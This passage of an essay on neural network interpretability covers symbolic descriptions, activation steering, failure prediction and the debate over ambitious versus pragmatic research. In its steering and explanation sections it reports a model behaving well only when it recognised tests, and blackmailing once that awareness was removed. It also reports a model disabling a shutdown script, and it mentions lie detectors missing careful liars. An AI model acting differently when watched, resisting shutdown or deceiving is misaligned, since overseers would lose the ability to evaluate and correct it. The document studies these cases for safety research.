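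A direct test of limitivism would measure the deviations at several stages of training, or in several sizes of the same model. If limitivism is right, the deviations should shrink as the network approaches one of the proposed limits. Deviations that stay the same size while the model gets better at its tasks are probably useful. McCoy and colleagues suggest that deviations may help networks combine strict rules with the looser, statistical side of language, but they leave the question to future research.

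### Symbols as an account of the problem

We can also keep the symbols without claiming that they describe anything inside the network. Griffiths and colleagues propose this for cases where the mechanism isn't symbolic, using David Marr's example of bird flight. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it. In the same way, logic or grammar can explain which problem a network solves, even if the network solves it by other means.

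This account explains why a network's answers follow the rules of grammar or arithmetic as often as they do, which a list of activations would not. Developers train language models on text, computer code and mathematics, all of which people produce with symbolic systems. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to what those systems require. The rule can be exactly true as a statement of the problem, however often the network fails to solve it.

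A description of the problem isn't enough to predict which mistakes a system will make. Griffiths and colleagues note that knowledge of the world interferes when people and language models judge whether an argument is valid. Logic defines the right answers, but we need an account of the mechanism to explain why a believable conclusion makes a bad argument look better. We also can't use a description of the problem to predict what happens if someone changes an activation.

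So this is a safe fallback position, but in some cases it is weaker than the evidence supports. Griffiths and colleagues wrote in 2025 that behaviour alone no longer shows that a mind or network uses symbols, and called for evidence from inside networks. The edits to GPT-OSS are such evidence, because we would not expect them to work if the symbols described only the problem.

### What an idealisation leaves out

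Scientists often use descriptions they know are partly false. A standard explanation of why halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure treats the molecules as points that never collide, although real molecules collide constantly. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2008 that such idealisations explain by leaving out what makes no difference. The collisions don't affect the relation between pressure and volume, and the explanation makes this clear by ignoring them.

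In a comment published with Smolensky's article, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick discussed which level of description helps us understand networks. He thought finding the level with useful generalisations mattered more than finding the level at which a description is exact. In his view, higher-level regularities matter most if they hold when the underlying details vary a lot, but we need to study the details if small changes in them often disrupt the regularities. Smolensky agreed that useful generalisations matter, but he thought researchers must also find out at which level a description can be exact. The answer determines whether they should look for a network that carries out an existing symbolic program or for one that only resembles it.

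The equality rule is an idealisation in this sense. It treats "different" as all or nothing, while the handmade network registers how large each difference is. Doubling both differences never affects the answer, and a small change to one of them rarely does. But once one difference is more than 199 times the other, their relative size affects the answer, and the rule leaves it out.

We can test an idealisation by varying the details it leaves out, as with the gates in a nerve membrane. A convenient fiction fails differently, because it includes something the system doesn't use. The description of GPT-4 as counting letters is a likely example, since its accuracy differed so much between lists of 29 and 30 letters that it probably wasn't even roughly counting them internally.

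### Looking at the misses

A good approximation and a fiction can both be right 90% of the time. Their errors are often more informative than their accuracy. We can collect the cases where the network departs from the symbolic description and check whether they are scattered or follow a pattern that the neural account predicts.

A network without built-in randomness makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input, so calling its mistakes "scattered" can only mean that nobody can predict them from the input or the activations without running the network to the end. If so, the symbolic description and its error rate are the best account available, much like Dennett's stripes with 10% noise.

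When a description's mistakes follow a pattern, we can use them to work out where it holds. David Touretzky, another of Smolensky's commentators, gave the example of a thermostat that bounces, briefly switching on and off when the room reaches the set temperature. Smolensky answered that we should write down the equations for the bouncing and derive the thermostat's simple rule from them as an approximation. The equations would also show how long the thermostat departs from the rule while it bounces, and when the rule fails altogether, for example if the temperature changes too fast for the thermostat to settle.

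We can make the same kind of prediction for the equality network. If we give it 10,000 random inputs in which both pairs differ, it should make about 67 mistakes, and in each, one difference should be more than 199 times the other. If the mistakes were spread randomly over the inputs, we would expect less than one of the 67 to be this lopsided. It is best to make the prediction before collecting the mistakes, because people can usually find some pattern in a list they have already seen.

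A pattern in the mistakes isn't enough to justify the symbolic description. The neural account must also explain the correct answers in terms of the same symbols. When the equality network is right, it is because it measures the difference within each pair and compares the two differences. This is roughly what the equality rule describes, so the rule is like Newton's laws. GPT-4 probably did well at 30 and badly at 29 because the number 30 is more common in text, in which case counting explains neither its successes nor its failures and is more like caloric.

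Sometimes the pattern only shows that the symbolic description is incomplete. Many children first say *went*, then start saying *goed*, and later return to *went*. Smolensky's explanation was that a network stores many verbs in the same connections, so when the child learns many regular verbs, the connections that produced *went* are no longer strong enough. But a symbolic theory can explain it too, if the child has learned a rule for adding *-ed* and applies it too widely. Before we treat a pattern as evidence for the neural account, we should check whether adding one more rule to the symbolic description would predict it equally well.

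For GPT-OSS, the results so far show that the misses are unevenly spread. These are some of the edits that McCoy and colleagues made to programs and sentences:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change how many times a program repeats something | 100% |
| Change one element of a list | 99% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Change which list a function applies to | 96% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 96% |
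| Change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 95% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89% |

Most of these figures are well above the overall average of 90.3%, so some of the other edits must have failed much more often. The relative clauses moved correctly more often than the prepositional phrases, even though they have more words, so the failures don't simply add up word by word. If each word had a 2% chance of going wrong, as with adjectives, we would expect a three-word prepositional phrase to move correctly 94% of the time and a four-word relative clause 92%.

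This suggests that the misses are not independent accidents, but nobody has yet shown what causes them. Researchers could look for the cause in the part of each vector that the formula leaves out. Smolensky expected this part to depend on context. He thought a network's pattern for coffee in a cup would differ from its pattern for coffee in a can, and that a cup of coffee would involve some features that belong to neither the coffee nor the cup alone, such as brown liquid touching porcelain. If the leftover part of a word's vector depends on the neighbouring words in this way, researchers should be able to use it to predict which edits will fail.

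## Deciding when a useful model is enough

A symbolic description that is right 90% of the time is good enough for some jobs and useless for others. People mostly want such descriptions for four purposes, and each requires a different standard.

| Purpose | What the description must get right | Is a good fit on familiar data enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering an output | What a change to the activations does to the outputs that matter | Often, if someone checks for side effects |
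| Flagging a failure | Which signals go with wrong answers | Yes, while the inputs stay similar |
| Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs | What the network does where rival rules disagree | No, because several rules may fit the familiar data |
| Predicting further training | Which parts of the network training will change or reuse | No, and there is little evidence yet on what would be enough |

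### Steering an output

To steer a network, researchers add a vector to its activations, or subtract one, while it runs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a case where this worked with very little understanding. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because Sonnet had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Anthropic's researchers made a vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers got this result without knowing how Sonnet recognises a test.

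They did need to check what the vector was doing, because the misbehaviour could have been a side effect of disturbing the activations. The successful vector sometimes led Sonnet to blackmail someone, but several others that also stopped it from mentioning tests did not.

Successful steering is only weak evidence about what a vector stands for. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a language model perform a particular task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 on the researchers' scale, and the others had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the others had larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67.

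The researchers also changed the labels the models had to answer with. Suppose a model must answer A for a friendly review and B for a hostile one, and the labels are then swapped. A vector that made the model treat the review as friendly should now produce B. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. The vector therefore seems to act on the output more directly than its description suggests. The description would still be useful as long as the labels stayed the same, but it would mislead anyone who changed them.

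Steering can also have the intended effect on average but get the details wrong. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) examines how readily four models read more into a word than it strictly means, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". Adding the same vector every time made such readings more common in all four models. But people and models draw this inference more readily for some words than others, and steering changed how the models ranked the words.

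### Flagging a failure

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests which signals best show whether a language model's answer is correct. In one of its five tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The symbolic description has one variable for whether the price is above the lower bound and another for whether it is below the upper bound. The answer is "yes" if both are true.

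The researchers used these variables to check answers to new prompts, in a method they call counterfactual simulation:

1. Use distributed alignment search on familiar prompts to find the coordinates that hold a variable.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and record those coordinates.
3. Copy them into runs on several familiar prompts that the model gets right.
4. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the symbolic description predicts. If it rarely does, flag the answer to the new prompt as doubtful.

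For example, a new prompt might ask whether an item at 7 lira costs between 5 and 9 lira. The price is above the lower bound. If we copy the variable that represents this into a run on a $6 item with bounds of $8 and $12, the answer should change from "no" to "yes". If it stays "no", the model probably didn't make the comparison properly for the lira prompt.

The researchers compared this method with two simpler signals, the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its own answer) and a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. They scored each signal by how often it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

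On familiar prompts, the probe was excellent at the price task, with a score of 0.955. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, it fell to 0.627. These are results for six of the ten kinds of altered prompt, with the best of four versions of the confidence score:

| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
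| Price range, new currency | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name completion, new language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new language | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Recalling facts, new worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, new wording | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

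Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten alterations, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. So a signal that merely fits can flag failures while the inputs stay the same, but a variable that the model uses is more reliable when the inputs change.

The advantage depends on how good the description is. On unaltered exam questions, simulation scored 0.785, below confidence at 0.810. The questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the researchers' description covered little more than their multiple-choice format. High interchange-intervention accuracy did not guarantee good error prediction either. Some variables in early layers had strong effects when swapped but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

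Even when every output looks fine, how the network reached it may be a concern. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a network that translates *The doctor lost a stethoscope* into Spanish with a male doctor. One unit controls the masculine form. If all the men in the data are doctors and all the doctors are men, "this unit detects doctors" and "this unit detects men" fit the data equally well. Only the first would mean that the network infers gender from profession. Telling them apart requires testing the network on sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

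### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, and hope that the simplified version works the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this hope on small transformers that complete strings of brackets. After ( [ { }, for example, the next closing bracket must be ], so the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this by tracking how deeply each bracket is nested.

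The researchers used 1,000 training strings to choose how to compress the vectors that the network uses for this search. With four numbers per vector, the compressed network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed version often disagreed with it. The compression seems to have kept coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that the original needs for harder strings.

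Another simplification made the network attend only to the bracket it ranked highest. This version matched the original on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so someone who relied on it would instead have overestimated the network.

The same problem appeared in transformers trained on Java code. When the researchers simplified one part that seems to copy earlier words, the network's predictions of repeated words stayed the same 75% of the time in Java but only 61% in an unfamiliar programming language. More deeply nested Java caused no such gap, perhaps because other clues in real code usually show which bracket comes next.

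Some later findings transfer better to new inputs. *RESCUE* (2026) located parts of two language models that contribute to recurring reasoning errors, then disabled the same parts on rephrased problems. Accuracy rose by an average of 15.0 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 46.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the most important part of a known circuit for name completion had almost the same effect when the sentences used different places and objects. Both tests changed the wording but kept the structure of the problem. Friedman and colleagues also changed the structure, which is probably a harder test.

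A description can predict new behaviour without identifying its cause. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly: accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or accept it only if the brackets are also properly nested. The rules give different answers for )(, which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on strings like )(.

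The researchers could usually predict which rule a network would follow from its attention on familiar strings. Networks were much more likely to follow the nesting rule if part of their attention mechanism distinguished positions where the string so far had more closing brackets than opening ones. When the researchers disabled the attention patterns, networks with one type of pattern got worse at the nesting rule, as expected, but networks with the more common type got better at it, so that pattern had been hindering them.

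The second type of pattern, like a barometer, predicts something it doesn't cause. Li and colleagues accept this and call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that a scientific concept only has to make good predictions. That is enough for their purpose, but someone who strengthened the pattern to make a network respect nesting would probably achieve the opposite. The method also needs many networks trained in similar ways, so that researchers can learn what the pattern correlates with. Developers of a large language model rarely have 270 versions to compare, while Huang and colleagues needed only one model.

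### Grading descriptions of neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also use prediction as their standard, but they predict activations instead of answers. Tigges and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, had AI agents write short descriptions of individual hidden units (neurons) in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They then graded the descriptions in three ways:

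- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation word by word, in passages where the neuron fires strongly. Putting the simulated values in place of a disabled neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable.
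- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass. If a neuron fires only for Colorado, the description "fires for American states" would still separate most of the passages that activate it from random text, but would wrongly predict that it fires on passages about Utah. Passing the third test shows that a description includes something the neuron responds to, but the neuron may also respond to other things.

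The second test is the most informative because it measures effects on the rest of the model. A neuron could track P perfectly even if the rest of the model did not use it, like the unused part in one of the equality circuits. Disabling such a neuron would do no damage, so there would be nothing to repair. But the result covers only strong activations. Disabling the weakest 92.2% of activations increased the model's prediction error by 2.9%, so they matter little on average, though they may matter more for particular inputs.

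Even a good description of every neuron would not describe an algorithm. In the equality network, someone could know exactly when each hidden unit is active and still not notice that the network compares two differences. Tigges and colleagues therefore also trace which neurons drive one another.

It can be hard to tell what a neuron does from the text that activates it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a companion essay by Cammarata, describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated jobs. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, it was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The researchers had missed this because their tool looked only at earlier words. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two poles. By a rough estimate, about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata notes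 that these figures depend on how heavily weak activations are weighted and what counts as a single job.

### Predicting what further training will do

A description that fits a trained network may be wrong after more training. Cammarata followed a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". It later detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first description was accurate at the time, but nobody could have predicted the last one from it alone.

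The bracket networks show why a fit to the answers is particularly weak evidence here. Both rules fitted the training data, and which one a network learned depended on its number of layers, its random starting weights and a setting that keeps weights small. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. The setting made nesting more likely in networks with two layers, but made counting more likely in those with one or three. Neither rule predicts these differences, or the stage some one-layer networks went through when their answers on unfamiliar strings apparently depended only on the first bracket.

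Researchers can use knowledge of a network's internals to intervene during training. Google DeepMind describes a project in which every training example contained a misleading cue and the researchers were not allowed to change the data. They found directions in the activations that represented the unwanted concept and removed them during training, which kept the network from learning the cue. This works only if training would otherwise use those directions. If they merely correlate with the cue in existing data, the network could presumably learn the cue another way.

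Instead of predicting, researchers could also describe the network again after each round of training, especially if software can do most of the describing. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that they would still need a theory of what makes two networks alike, because without one they could not compare the descriptions.

### Full understanding or whatever works

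Google DeepMind's post also started a dispute about what interpretability researchers should aim for. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It now recommends choosing a concrete task that stands in for a long-term goal, trying the simplest methods first, and judging research by whether it helps with the task.

The team's main example is its own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. It had measured how accurately these tools reconstructed a network's activations, but learned little from better scores about what the tools were good for. It learned more by trying to use them. For instance, it had expected probes built on their features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

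Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works again, without knowing when the problem will return. A person who understands the mechanism can tell whether a fix works for the right reason and which changes would break it. Gao adds that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply.

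Gao also sees measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained name completion with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. OpenAI has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in networks it trained specially to be easy to interpret. Gao admits that all existing methods score zero on the strictest tests of explanation anyone has proposed, and takes this as a sign of how much room there is to improve.

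One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because AI systems take in more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. The commenter also saw little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable.

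A commenter on Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that great discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply, criticises judging interpretability by a chosen measure of practical success. Google DeepMind had already acknowledged part of this danger: a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss every model that lies more carefully.

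The two sides disagree more about where researchers should spend their time than about what counts as good evidence. Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction as a concrete task, even when the only aim is understanding, and Gao also wants measurable results. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six in the field, and write that it is still unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss.

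### When success is evidence of explanation

Someone who only needs accurate predictions can do without an explanation. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) discusses networks that accurately predict the paths of planets. Newton's laws predict the same paths, so they also predict the networks' answers. But researchers who examined the networks' activations consistently found that the networks had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Although the laws explain the planets' motion, they don't explain how the networks produce their answers. They are still a useful model of those answers on familiar orbits.

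A successful prediction is evidence for an explanation if the prediction would probably have failed had the explanation been false. Google DeepMind gives an example in which researchers never looked inside the network. In an experiment, its model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like an attempt to survive. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it had been told both to finish a set of problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini complied every time. A model trying to survive would probably still have resisted sometimes.

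This explains why Gemini resisted in that experiment, but it doesn't describe how Gemini weighs two instructions. Someone would need to know more to predict what Gemini would do with a different conflict or after more training. Even a detailed account might cover only some inputs. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asked whether a network might have a good explanation for each small region of its possible inputs but no good explanation that covers them all. If so, anyone using one of these explanations would also need a way to tell when a new input falls outside its region.
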